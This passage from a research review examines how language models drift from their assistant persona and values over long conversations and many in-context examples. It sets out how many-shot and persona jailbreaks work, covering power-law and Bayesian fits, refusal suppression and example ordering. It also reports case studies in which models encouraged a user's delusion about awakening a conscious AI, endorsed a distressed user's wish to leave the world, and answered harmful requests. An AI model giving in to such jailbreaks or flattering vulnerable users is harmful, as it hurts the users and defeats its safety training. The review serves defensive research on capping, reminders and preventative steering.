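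A = z(self-direction) − z(security)

or the same difference for the other pair, where z is the probe's score on a standardised scale.

The three assistant models, Qwen3-14B and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all favoured self-direction and universalism on average. When the researchers gave neither the user nor the assistant any instruction about values, the difference between self-direction and security in Qwen fell by 0.87 between the first and last turns. It still fell by 0.70 when the user argued for self-direction, and by 1.18 when the user argued for security. In the two Llamas it rose slightly without any instruction, so conversation does not generally weaken self-direction.

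Users could also change which value the models favoured. When they pushed for power, the average score moved to the power side in all three models. Pushing for security lowered the score for self-direction, but the models still favoured self-direction, probably because they had favoured it more strongly to begin with.

A falling score may just mean that the conversation has moved on to practical details, not that the model cares less about self-direction, because the labels describe what a text expresses. The probe was only moderately accurate (its scores had a rank correlation of about 0.66 with the labels), and Liscio and colleagues trained it on separate passages, not conversations. Since A is a difference, it can't show which of the two values moved.

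*Don't Ask* (2026) tested whether probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity still work after the first turn of a conversation. It used eight models, with instructions that placed the model at one end or the other of each scale. From turn 2 to turn 10, the probes still separated the two ends in the right direction in all 32 combinations of model and state, though the probes for interest and impulsivity became somewhat less sensitive. These states aren't values, but the results suggest that a probe can keep working through an ordinary conversation.

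Much of the apparent gradual drift may be a difference between a model's first reply and its later ones. Wellbeing scores fell by 0.63 standard deviations over ten turns, but only 0.17 of that came after the second turn. Qwen's self-direction scores were also highest in the first reply.

### Movement along the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues measured how far a model's character moves from the Assistant during a conversation. They had other language models play users in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy and philosophical discussion of AI. For each kind they invented five users with 20 topics each, giving 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. They then projected the model's average activation at each turn onto the Assistant Axis.

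The models stayed close to the Assistant in coding and writing conversations. All three moved well away from it in therapy and philosophy conversations, with each of the three simulated users. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models near the Assistant. They moved away when users described emotional distress, asked for a particular literary voice or pressed them to say what their experience was like.

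To see what determined the model's position on the axis, the researchers turned each user message into a vector with a text encoder and used it to predict the position of the next reply and the change since the previous one. The predictions explained 53% to 77% of the variation for position (R² = 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% for the change (R² = 0.10). The researchers conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and less on where the model was before.

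If the user's latest message largely determines how far the model is from the Assistant, a conversation that steadily becomes more emotional will move the model steadily, even though no movement accumulates inside it. The word "drift" suggests instead that small movements add up, so that a model far from the Assistant would stay there until something brought it back.

The regression can't establish this by itself, though. Suppose that the position depends *only* on the latest message. The change since the last reply then depends on the latest two messages, and in a simple linear model the latest one explains

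R² = (1 − ρ) / 2

where ρ is the correlation between successive positions. If ρ is 0.8, because users tend to stay on one subject, R² is 0.10. So the low figure is what we would expect from a model whose earlier positions have no effect. But a message about grief also reveals that the conversation is probably a therapy session, in which the model may have been far from the Assistant for several turns. Some of the high R² for position could therefore come from the rest of the conversation.

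A case study gives clearer evidence that the movement is reversible. Qwen was prompted to play a broker who deals in insider information, which put it far from the Assistant. It moved back into the Assistant's range as the user asked for ordinary explanations about trading. It had consistently answered earlier unethical questions, but after moving back it refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the runs.

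### The same question after different histories

A better test of whether earlier turns matter is to keep the last message the same and change everything before it. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ContextEcho*, using real programming sessions that developers had donated. They copied a session at a chosen point, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, and then discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect the rest of the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure.

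When asked for its favourite programming language, a model typically said that it had no preferences after filler, but chose Python after a real session. A judge model rated how much replies sounded like the usual assistant, on a scale from 0 to 3. In 17 of 23 models, ratings on coding-related questions were at least 0.30 lower after the real session than after filler. The gap was present at the earliest point measured and didn't grow steadily. In the most closely studied session, it averaged 0.72 across 12 measurement points.

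Conversation history can therefore affect a reply even when the latest message is the same. But sessions from unrelated projects and real sessions in shuffled order had a similar effect, which suggests that the models were reacting to being in the middle of programming work, not to a particular series of events.

This result does not necessarily contradict the stable coding conversations that Lu and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. A model can stay near the Assistant on the axis while it writes code and still answer a personal question more freely afterwards. The donated sessions were also far longer than Lu and colleagues' conversations and included software tools. Neither result shows a change of values, since an assistant can name a favourite language without valuing honesty any less.

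### Does moving away from the Assistant lead to harm?

Lu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 between a model's distance from the Assistant and the rate at which it later gave harmful answers, but their conversations were only two turns long. In the first turn, the model took on one of 275 roles and answered a harmless question. In the second, it received a harmful request, such as one for advice on a ransomware attack. The researchers tested 440 harmful requests after each of 2,750 opening turns.

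Models near the Assistant end almost never gave harmful answers, while those further away sometimes did. Distance from that end accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harm (the squared correlations). Much of the rest presumably depends on which character the model has moved towards.

The evidence from long conversations consists of a few case studies with simulated users. In one, a user became convinced that they were awakening a conscious AI and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen replied cautiously at first but ended up far from the Assistant and called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama encouraged a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. These cases show that movement along the axis and replies like these can occur together, but not how often, or whether the movement caused the replies. The researchers also tested whether keeping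 the model near the Assistant prevents such replies, which bears on the cause.

### What models say and do after persuasion or reading

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, studied only the models' outputs. They asked a model for its opinion, had it complete a task and then asked again. They also recorded behaviour, such as which tool the model chose when each choice implied an opinion. Some models debated another model for up to ten rounds about moral dilemmas and safety questions. Others read political texts of up to 80,000 words or researched a political subject online. The table shows how often the stated opinion and the behaviour changed.

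| Model | Debate: opinion / behaviour | Reading: opinion / behaviour | Research: opinion / behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% / 40.6% | 13.5% / 10.1% | 1.7% / 9.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% / 40.0% | 18.4% / 17.8% | 10.6% / 14.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% / 17.8% | 6.7% / 15.6% | 5.3% / 10.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% / 23.9% | 12.2% / 9.1% | 10.1% / 8.1% |

When the other model used a chosen persuasion technique, GPT-5 changed its stated opinion even more often, in up to 72.7% of cases. Stated opinions changed within the first few rounds, while changes in behaviour kept accumulating. So a model may appear to have settled on a view while its actions are still changing.

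The high figures for debate partly reflect the choice of questions. The researchers selected safety questions on which the two models already disagreed, with one helping and the other refusing. The debate and reading figures also come from different questions, so it is hard to say how much more effective debate is than reading.

One result suggests that reading changes a model's voice as well as the facts available to it. When the researchers masked the 200 sentences most closely related to each political question, Grok 4 still changed its stated opinion in 90% of cases after reading conservative texts. A model that continues in the voice of a conservative author would behave this way. But the researchers chose the sentences by similarity of meaning, which may have missed some relevant arguments, and they didn't examine the model's activations.

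A change can also fade if nothing sustains it. In an experiment in *VALUEFLOW* (2026), a prompt given only at the first turn strongly raised or lowered a model's benevolence. Over the next 100 turns of questions, the model's answers gradually returned towards neutral.

### When drift levels off

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that divergence in long conversations tends to settle at a stable level. In one of their tasks, a model had to keep rewriting a passage in a formal style while the user increasingly asked for something chattier. At each turn they compared the model's probabilities for the next token, q, with those of GPT-4.1, p, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

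D = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

D is 0 when the two models assign identical probabilities to every token y, and it grows as they diverge. Over eight turns, D fluctuated but did not rise steadily. To explain this, the researchers fitted the change in D from one turn to the next as a + bD. They interpreted a negative b as a force that pulls the model back towards an equilibrium.

b can be negative without a restoring force. If D were independent random noise around a fixed average, an unusually high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and the expected slope would be −1, with an R² of 0.5. For GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B without reminders of the task, the fitted slopes were −0.96 and −1.05, and R² was 0.49 for both. The data are therefore evidence that D stays roughly level, but not that a force restores it. In addition, the task measured how well models followed instructions, not what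 they valued.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate controversial topics for 20 turns and used a text encoder to turn their replies into vectors. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies tended to end up in a region of the vector space characteristic of that model. Ko and Geiping cite an example from Anthropic, in which copies of Claude Opus 4 usually progressed from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols, a state Anthropic called "spiritual bliss".

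Their main measure of separation between regions is weak. It divides the average squared distance to the nearest other model's final replies by the model's own spread, and they treat a score above 1 as evidence of separation. But two models with identical sets of final replies would score 2, and four of the eight models scored below that. Repeated runs with different random seeds ended in similar regions, which is better evidence.

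Different models also influenced each other when they debated. On a scale from 0, where a model ends up when debating itself, to 1, where its partner ends up when debating itself, GPT-4.1 nano moved to 0.67 on average and Claude Haiku only to 0.27. Much of this shift was in style, such as flattery or comments about the conversation itself. Opinions changed less predictably. When models had no side to defend, each settled at its own level of support for the topics and didn't become more extreme. When they were assigned sides, some moved towards neutral, while Grok kept its strong position.

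### A society of agents with assigned values

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, found very little drift in the values personas expressed across conversations. They created about 1,200 personas from respondents to the World Values Survey. Each persona had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from valuing survival to valuing self-expression. The personas held about six conversations each, on topics such as the retirement age, and carried a summary of each conversation into the next. A judge model then estimated the values they expressed.

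Under the stricter of two scoring rules, only 1.9% to 6.4% of personas drifted, depending on the model. But between 55% and 68% had failed to express their assigned values in the first two conversations. Personas assigned moderate values often failed and tended to end up with traditional, survival-oriented values.

The low drift figures also depend on how the researchers defined drift. They compared each persona's first two conversations with its whole history, including those two. Any change during the first two conversations became part of the baseline, and the overlap made later changes look smaller. The judge's ratings agreed only moderately with those of human annotators.

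### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measure change from different starting points. In one condition tested by Liscio and colleagues, the system prompt told Qwen to favour self-direction while the user favoured security. Qwen's score was 2.10 after the first turn, fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second, and stayed there. Comparing the last turn with the first would show a large change, but comparing it with the second would show almost none. In the debates run by Geng and colleagues, the starting point is an opinion given before any conversation. In the agent-society study, it comes after two whole conversations, when a change this rapid would already be over.

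The studies also applied different kinds of pressure. GPT-5's opponents argued against it in every round, while the user in the chakras conversation kept encouraging the model's claims. In the *VALUEFLOW* experiment, nothing reinforced the value after the first turn. The personas in the agent society had partners who disagreed with them, but every conversation came with a description of the persona and a record of its earlier views.

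Broad measures can miss a change confined to one subject. The chakras conversation reversed the scores on one subject but barely changed those on general facts, so an average over many subjects would have shown little movement. Measures of writing style or instruction-following could also stay level, because they don't track which claims the model treats as true.

In the agent society, low drift may reflect the underlying model more than the personas. A persona that never expressed its assigned values could not drift away from them, and its later consistency could simply come from the model's defaults. Defaults were also hard to overcome in the experiments of Liscio and colleagues. When the assistant and the user argued for opposing values, the value that the model already favoured came out ahead in 39 of 48 comparisons, whichever side argued for it.

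## How do many examples in the context shift a model's values?

A user can get a language model to play a character by showing how the character behaves, without naming or describing it. If a prompt lists English words, each followed by its French translation, the model will usually translate the next word without instructions. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. The model's weights don't change, so the effect lasts only as long as the examples stay in the context. If the examples are questions with a ruthless character's answers, the most likely continuation is another ruthless answer. In the twenty-questions comparison, each example rules out some of the characters who might be speaking.

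### From a few examples to hundreds

At the start of 2023, models could typically process about as much text at once as a long essay. A year later, some could process several long novels, enough for hundreds of examples. Cem Anil and colleagues tested how that many examples affected safety training, and Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) summarises the results. They gave models up to 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant answered questions it should have declined, followed by a new question of that kind. The models still tended to decline after a handful of exchanges but often answered after a large number.

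The change followed a *power law*. If p is the probability of the undesirable reply after n examples, the simplest version is

−ln p = C·n^(−α)

where C and α are constants. The left-hand side shrinks towards zero as the reply becomes more likely. If α is 0.5, each fourfold increase in n halves it. Anil and colleagues found the same kind of law for harmless tasks, so the effect seems to be ordinary in-context learning applied to bad behaviour. Larger models often needed fewer examples. Fine-tuning models to refuse such prompts only raised the number required.

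Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, replicated the power law on Llama-3.1-8B but had more success with fine-tuning. In earlier work, fine-tuning had made the bad reply less likely at the outset but hadn't changed how quickly examples made it more likely. Ackerman and Panickssery used about 4,000 training conversations, some of which contained many bad replies followed by a good one. After this training, extra examples no longer made the bad reply more likely in three of their four test sets. In the fourth, extra examples still slowly made it more likely, and they project that the model would start to give in after about 256 examples, which is about four times as much text as they could fit in its context.

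### Examples as evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, explain these curves with Bayes' theorem. Let c be the demonstrated character, c′ any other way of behaving, and x the examples. Then

log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The left-hand side is the log-odds that the character is speaking. The first term on the right is the prior, which measures how plausible the character was before any examples. The second is the evidence, which measures how much better the examples fit this character than the alternatives.

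For an ideal reasoner, N equally informative examples would provide N times as much evidence as one. Language models learn more slowly, so the researchers model the evidence from N examples as γN^(1−α), where γ and α are constants fitted to the data.

If a linear score like a probe's gives the log-odds, steering raises them by the same amount whatever the activation was beforehand. The researchers therefore treat steering as a change to the prior:

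log-odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log-odds without examples or steering, m is the steering strength, and a is the effect of one unit of steering. In the following example, b = −8, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so the evidence is the square root of N. The last column includes steering with a·m = 2.

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability of acting in character | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
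| 0 | −8 | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| 4 | −6 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 16 | −4 | 2% | 12% |
| 36 | −2 | 12% | 50% |
| 64 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| 100 | +2 | 88% | 98% |

The first 16 examples add 4 to the log-odds, but the probability rises by only 2 percentage points. The next 48 also add 4, and the probability rises by 48 points. The behaviour changes abruptly even though the evidence accumulates smoothly, because a change in log-odds has little effect on a probability close to zero. A developer who tested the model with 16 examples would see almost no effect, even though the log-odds were already halfway to the point where the character takes over.

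Steering looks similarly harmless when there are no examples, raising the probability from 0.03% to 0.2%. After 36 examples, the same steering raises it from 12% to 50%. The crossover point, where the log-odds reach zero, is

N* = [−(b + a·m) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

which is 8² = 64 examples without steering and 6² = 36 with it.

### How well does the account fit?

Bigelow and colleagues asked models whether they would say statements such as "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want". The examples before each question showed the answers of one of five characters: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist, or someone who believes life has no meaning. Half the in-character answers were "Yes" and half were "No", so a model couldn't match the character by always agreeing. The researchers used up to 128 examples and averaged the results over 100 random selections for each number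 of examples.

They fitted the equation to results at some steering strengths and used it to predict results at others. For Llama-3.1-8B, predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98, and predicted and actual crossover points at 0.97. Two other small models gave similar results. The equation also fitted Llama-3.1-70B well (0.98), but that model took on the characters after only a few examples. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits the model was already likely to express, such as an interest in science.

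The correlations are impressive, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers fitted the constants separately for each combination of model and character, and the equation only had to predict averages at new steering strengths, not the behaviour of a new character. Other equations can also produce such curves. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) found that three laws without a Bayesian interpretation fitted seven models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, about as well as a Bayesian law did. On small models trained on artificial data, the Bayesian law was the most accurate at predicting a whole curve from its first 5%. Arora and colleagues don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian.

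Steering also didn't always work as the equation predicts. It had no clear effect on one model, phi-4-mini-instruct, and in the others it worked only at one or a few layers. Very strong steering pushed the answers towards 50% regardless of how many examples came first. When the researchers extracted the steering vector from prompts that already contained examples, it pointed in a noticeably different direction and had a weaker effect for the same vector length. A theory with one fixed direction per character doesn't explain this. It also doesn't allow for overlap between concepts, but in *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a model towards sadness also affected how strongly it represented anger.

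Bigelow and colleagues use "belief" to mean the probability that the model assigns to a concept, and they assume that this equals the probability of the matching answer. A 90% belief in the psychopath therefore means a 90% chance of answering as the psychopath would, not that the model considers itself a psychopath or approves of what psychopaths do. The equation worked almost as well (0.96) when the examples taught Llama to swap the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" on financial news, a task that involves no character. So a good fit shows that examples accumulate like evidence for a pattern, whether or not that pattern is a set of values.

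The account does help describe what post-training changes. Arora and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that post-training had lowered the prior for unsafe behaviour (b in the equation), but the examples still provided evidence, and enough of them brought the behaviour out. The flatter curves that Ackerman and Panickssery obtained suggest that training aimed at this problem can also reduce the effect of the examples.

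### What moves inside the model

If examples add up gradually, a model's activations should change before its behaviour does. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. They plotted the activations for ordinary harmful and harmless requests in two dimensions, then added those for one harmful request preceded by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 bad examples. With one example, the request's activations lay among those of harmful requests. The activations moved steadily as the number of examples grew, and with 16 they lay on the harmless side.

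The researchers then added one counter-example, a harmful request followed by a refusal, after the user's request. This restored refusals in many cases, which they explain as a push back towards the region of harmful requests. But these models process text from left to right, so a later example can't change the activations already computed for the request. It can only affect later tokens, including those from which the model writes its reply.

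Chen and colleagues also argue that reading harmful examples is equivalent to briefly fine-tuning the model on them. Their derivation is a first-order approximation that assumes small updates. Because it averages the updates over the examples, it doesn't by itself explain why the activations move further as more examples are added.

A model's activations can move in directions unrelated to the concept a researcher cares about. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) studied how models represent a graph when given walks through it. Adding examples shifted the activations almost at right angles to the directions that represented the graph. In the wallet example, adding (0, 0, 5) to an activation would be such a shift, because the score from w = (1, −1, 0) stays the same. However, the directions that represented the graph also changed with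 the number of examples. A probe trained on prompts without examples might therefore become inaccurate even if the model still represented the concept.

### What mixed examples teach

All the examples in these jailbreak experiments showed bad conduct, so the models could have learned to answer harmful requests or simply to answer every request. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, separated the two by mixing in ordinary requests with helpful answers. They tested four models on 1,404 harmful requests and fitted

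log-odds of complying = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1)

where N_h is the number of harmful examples and N_b the number of benign ones. If models only learned to answer everything, the two kinds would have the same effect.

| Model | β₂ | Effect of adding benign examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | Less compliance |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | Less compliance |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 | No significant effect |
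| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | Slightly more compliance |

For Llama, 63 benign examples would lower the log-odds of compliance by about 0.74, enough to reduce a 50% compliance rate to 32%. GPT-OSS-20B rarely complied, whatever the mixture of examples.

A simple Bayesian model with two characters, the Assistant and someone who helps with anything, predicts the OLMo result. Both characters would answer an ordinary request, so a benign example isn't evidence for either character. Llama and Gemma apparently treat ordinary helpfulness as evidence for the Assistant, which is how Dai and Patel interpret the result. The benign examples came before the harmful ones in this test, so they didn't reduce compliance by separating the harmful examples from the final request.

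The effect also depends on training. An earlier version of OLMo, trained with supervised fine-tuning but not preference optimisation, complied *more* often after benign examples (β₂ = +0.092). Its refusals seem to have depended on how cooperative the conversation was overall. Preference optimisation removed this effect, but OLMo was the only model with earlier versions available to test.

The order of the examples also matters. The simple Bayesian equation doesn't allow for this, because it adds up the evidence, and a sum is the same in any order. With 32 examples of each kind, Gemma complied about 35 percentage points more often when the harmful ones came last than when they came first. The difference was about 19 points for Llama and 13 for OLMo.

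Models can also copy the form of the examples without copying the behavior. When every example answer began with "Answer:", Llama used the same opening in 87% of its refusals. Gemma copied the opening "Sure I can help with that!" in 52% of its compliant replies but almost never when it refused.

### Value, character or refusal?

When a model starts answering harmful requests, its value concept may have changed, or its estimate of which character is speaking, or only its tendency to refuse. The last two are hard to separate because the character can affect whether the model refuses. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, extracted a direction for a compliant persona and found that it was only weakly opposed to the refusal direction (cosine similarities of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen). Steering Llama towards this persona still cut its refusals from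 97.4% to 1.6%, but over half the answers were incoherent or only partly harmful.

Deleting the compliant component at the layer where the researchers had added it restored refusals almost completely, but that mostly undid the intervention. Deleting it two layers later still brought refusals back to 85.9%, which is better evidence that the persona direction was suppressing them. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona prevents the model from expressing a refusal it still computes. However, the direction came from instructions to be compliant, so it may represent willingness to help more than a particular character.

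*HARC* reports a similar result for a jailbreak that asks the model to adopt a persona. The refusal signal fell but the harmfulness signal remained, and the model also represented the content as harmful while writing it. The study didn't test prompts with many examples, but its method would show whether they work the same way.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) offers a way to measure the character estimate. The method treats an activation as a mixture of vectors for several personas and interprets the weights as the model's belief about who is speaking. An experimenter could track these weights alongside the other signals as examples accumulate. The table shows what to expect if only one of the three things changes, assuming that the value concept is character-relative.

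| Measurement | Value concept | Character estimate | Tendency to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on the persona vectors | Stay with the Assistant | Move to the demonstrated character | Stay with the Assistant |
| Harmfulness and refusal signals | Either may change | Harmfulness stays, refusal may fall | Harmfulness stays, refusal falls |
| Choices between harmless tasks | May change | May change | Stay the same |
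| Does a preference probe trained on several characters still predict choices? | Less well | Yes | Yes |

The yes/no questions about characters are evidence against an explanation based only on refusal, because neither "yes" nor "no" was a refusal. Llama must have learned which statements suited the character, though it could have treated this as a classification task, as it did with the swapped labels. Dai and Patel measured only refusals, so their evidence for a change in the character estimate is indirect. Chen and colleagues' map can't separate harmfulness from refusal, because models normally refuse the harmful requests on it.

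None of these experiments tested whether the value concept changed. A preference probe could test this, but the graph results suggest training a new probe at each number of examples and comparing it with the original. If the new probe worked and the original failed, the model would still represent the character's preferences, but along a different direction.

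## Can the assistant character be held in place?

Long conversations and large numbers of examples can move a model away from the Assistant persona. Developers can try to prevent this while the model is running, by adjusting its activations or reminding it of its character, or they can train the character more firmly into the weights. Any of these methods might preserve the way the Assistant sounds without preserving its values.

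### How activation capping works

Ordinary steering adds the same amount to every activation, whether or not the model has moved. Lu and colleagues introduced *activation capping*, which changes an activation only when it lies too far from the Assistant. At each token, the rule is

h ← h − v·min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and ⟨h,v⟩ is the projection, which measures how far h extends in the Assistant's direction. The lowest projection allowed is τ.

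Suppose τ = 2 and v = (1, 0, 0). The activation (1.2, 3, 4) has a projection of 1.2, which is 0.8 below τ. The minimum of −0.8 and 0 is −0.8, and subtracting −0.8 × v raises the projection to 2, giving (2, 3, 4). For (2.5, 3, 4), the projection is above τ, so the minimum is 0 and the activation doesn't change. Despite its name, the cap works as a floor here, and it corrects the model's position only along v.

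To choose τ, the researchers collected projections from 912,000 responses, some from the default Assistant and some from other characters, and tried thresholds at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th gave the best balance between preventing harm and preserving ability. It is also close to the default Assistant's average. Because the Assistant sits near one end of the axis, the percentiles are presumably counted down from that end. If so, the cap raises the projections of most responses given in character, and slightly raises those of many ordinary Assistant responses.

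Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The researchers tried blocks of adjacent layers at different depths and settled on layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

### What capping does to harmful replies

They tested the cap on 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character likely to help with something harmful. Capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60%. It did not lower overall performance on samples from four benchmarks, covering instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU Pro), mathematics (GSM8k) and emotional intelligence (EQ-Bench). Some settings raised scores slightly.

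A 60% reduction still leaves many harmful answers. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Cutting those rates by 60% would leave success rates of about 26% to 35%, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same questions came without a jailbreak. The researchers also used the jailbreak results to choose the layers and threshold, so the reduction might be smaller on new prompts.

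As a separate check, the researchers replayed the case-study conversations in which models had drifted, using the same user messages and applying the cap throughout. Qwen no longer encouraged the user who believed they were awakening a conscious AI, and discussed the question with appropriate caution. In another conversation, Qwen had originally promised to be an isolated user's companion forever. With the cap, it was still supportive but suggested contact with other people. Llama treated a user's suicidal thoughts as serious distress instead of endorsing the wish to leave the world behind.

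These replays used identical user messages, so they are better evidence than the correlation that distance from the Assistant contributes to harmful replies. However, there are only a few replays, and real users would have responded differently to the capped replies.

### Distance, role-play and the choice of models

One objection is that a character's distance from the Assistant doesn't measure how harmful it is, since the angel and the demon are about equally far away. Suppose the angel's activation is (1.2, 3, 4) and the demon's is (1.2, −3, 4). The cap raises the first number of each to 2 but leaves the second, which distinguishes them, unchanged. The cap makes the demon safer only if the later layers respond differently to that second number once the model is closer to the Assistant.

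The jailbreak results suggest that they often do. A cap also doesn't need to distinguish angels from demons if it moves both towards a character that rarely causes harm, but it then interferes with the angel for no benefit. Developers could reduce this interference by applying the cap only when a trait vector, such as the one for evil, is also active, though this would depend on the trait vector remaining accurate as the character changes.

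That drawback matters most for legitimate role-play. A novelist who asks for a convincing extremist wants a character with extreme views. When Lu and colleagues steered Llama towards the Assistant, an eco-extremist it was playing recommended boycotts and reports to regulators instead of vandalism and cyber attacks. This change helps defend against jailbreaks, but it makes the character unconvincing. None of the four benchmarks measures how well a model plays a character, so their stable scores don't show that role-play is unharmed.

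The best reply is the insider-trading case, in which Qwen still played the broker when capped, but refused unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. A cap can therefore change the help a user gets while preserving some of the role-play. Developers could also relax the cap in fiction-writing products, but then anyone seeking harmful instructions could ask for them as fiction.

The evidence for capping also comes mainly from two models, neither of which is a frontier model, and the researchers turned off Qwen's reasoning mode. Gemma has a similar axis, but finding a direction in a model doesn't guarantee that intervening on it will work, as Gilg and colleagues found with the preference vector in Qwen.

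### Reminding the model of its character

Reminders don't require access to a model's activations, so they can work on commercial models that users reach only through an interface. Ding and colleagues found that a single prompt restating the intended character made replies sound more like the usual assistant in all 23 models they tested, from ten organisations. Compacting the context, which replaces a long history with a summary, didn't reliably do this.

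*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared reminders with different content and timing. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations lasted 28 turns. After every four turns, four judge models rated the student's symptoms on an 18-item clinical questionnaire with a maximum score of 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so the student gradually lost the symptoms that defined the character.

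The researchers gave reminders either on a fixed schedule or only when the score had moved by more than about four points. The table shows how much each kind slowed the decline after reminders began.

| Content of the reminder | Fixed schedule | When the score has moved |
|---|---|---|
| Full description of the character | 35% | 38% |
| Two sentences telling the model to remember it | 22% | 27% |
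| New instructions about specific behaviours | Not tested | 87% |

Waiting for the character to drift before correcting it gave no clear overall advantage, perhaps because the character had already slipped by then. The content of the correction mattered more than its timing. In the most successful method, another model identified which symptoms had become too weak or too strong and wrote a short instruction to correct them. That model was given scores from the same questionnaire the researchers used to measure success, so its instructions may have improved the scores more than they improved the portrayal. Even these instructions didn't stop the decline completely.

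It is uncertain how far these results apply to the Assistant, because the student character departs from the model's default. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), models told to be sarcastic or cold also moved back towards their default style over long conversations. So a prompted character may need reminders to keep it from drifting back towards the Assistant, while the Assistant needs them only when a conversation moves it away from the default.

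### Monitoring traits and preventing them in training

A persona vector can reveal a change in one trait that the Assistant Axis might miss. Developers compute the projection on the sycophancy vector, for example, during a conversation or at intervals during training, and investigate if it rises. They can also check training data before using it, by comparing the projection of each example's response with that of the response the model would have given. If the example's projection is much higher, this suggests that training on it will strengthen the trait.

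Anthropic tested this on a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Models trained on the examples with the highest differences became more evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up than models trained on random examples, and training on those with the lowest differences usually had the opposite effect. The method also found examples that a judge model had missed, such as requests for romantic role-play, which activated the sycophancy vector.

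Sometimes developers need the data despite its side effects. They can train on it and then subtract the unwanted trait's vector whenever the model runs. Anthropic found that this reduced the trait but also made the models less capable. *Preventative steering* instead adds the vector during training and stops afterwards. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes a version that applies ordinary steering at every token throughout training.

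Steering a model towards sycophancy during training can keep the training from making it more sycophantic, because training changes the weights only as far as needed to fit the data. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine. Suppose the data would normally shift the model 3 units towards sycophancy. If researchers supply all 3 units by steering, training doesn't need to change the weights to produce them, and the model is back where it started when the steering stops. If they supply only 2, training shifts the weights by the remaining 1.

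By the same arithmetic, steering while training on harmless data should push the trait *below* its starting point. With 2 units added and none needed, the weights must learn −2 to compensate. A 2025 post by Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi, *follow up experiments on preventative steering*, reports a similar effect. Training on correct medical answers with the sycophancy or hallucination vector added reduced those traits from their ordinary levels to almost zero.

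In their main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended. This also made the model more likely to invent things, plausibly because its earlier training gave it no reason to state either a new fact or an invention. They then compared the two kinds of steering, each at the strength that returned the rate of invention to its original level.

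| Condition | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before training | 6% |
| Training without steering | 93% |
| Training, then subtracting the vector | 37% |
| Preventative steering | 79% |

Preventative steering therefore kept most of the new knowledge, and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed the same. The remaining loss of 14 points suggests that the vector captures more than a tendency to invent facts, or that learning a fact and becoming willing to make uncertain claims are partly the same change.

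A model can score well on MMLU even if the rest of its character has changed. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that promoted sycophancy or hallucination, and measured whether steering also affected their answers to harmful requests. Without steering, the models showed the trained trait in 89% to 100% of cases. The table shows the results at the greatest steering strength tested.

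| Model | Sycophancy remaining | Hallucination remaining | Success of harmful requests in the hallucination test, without and with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 95% | 61% / 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 77% | 72% / 4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76% | 70% | 91% / 6% |

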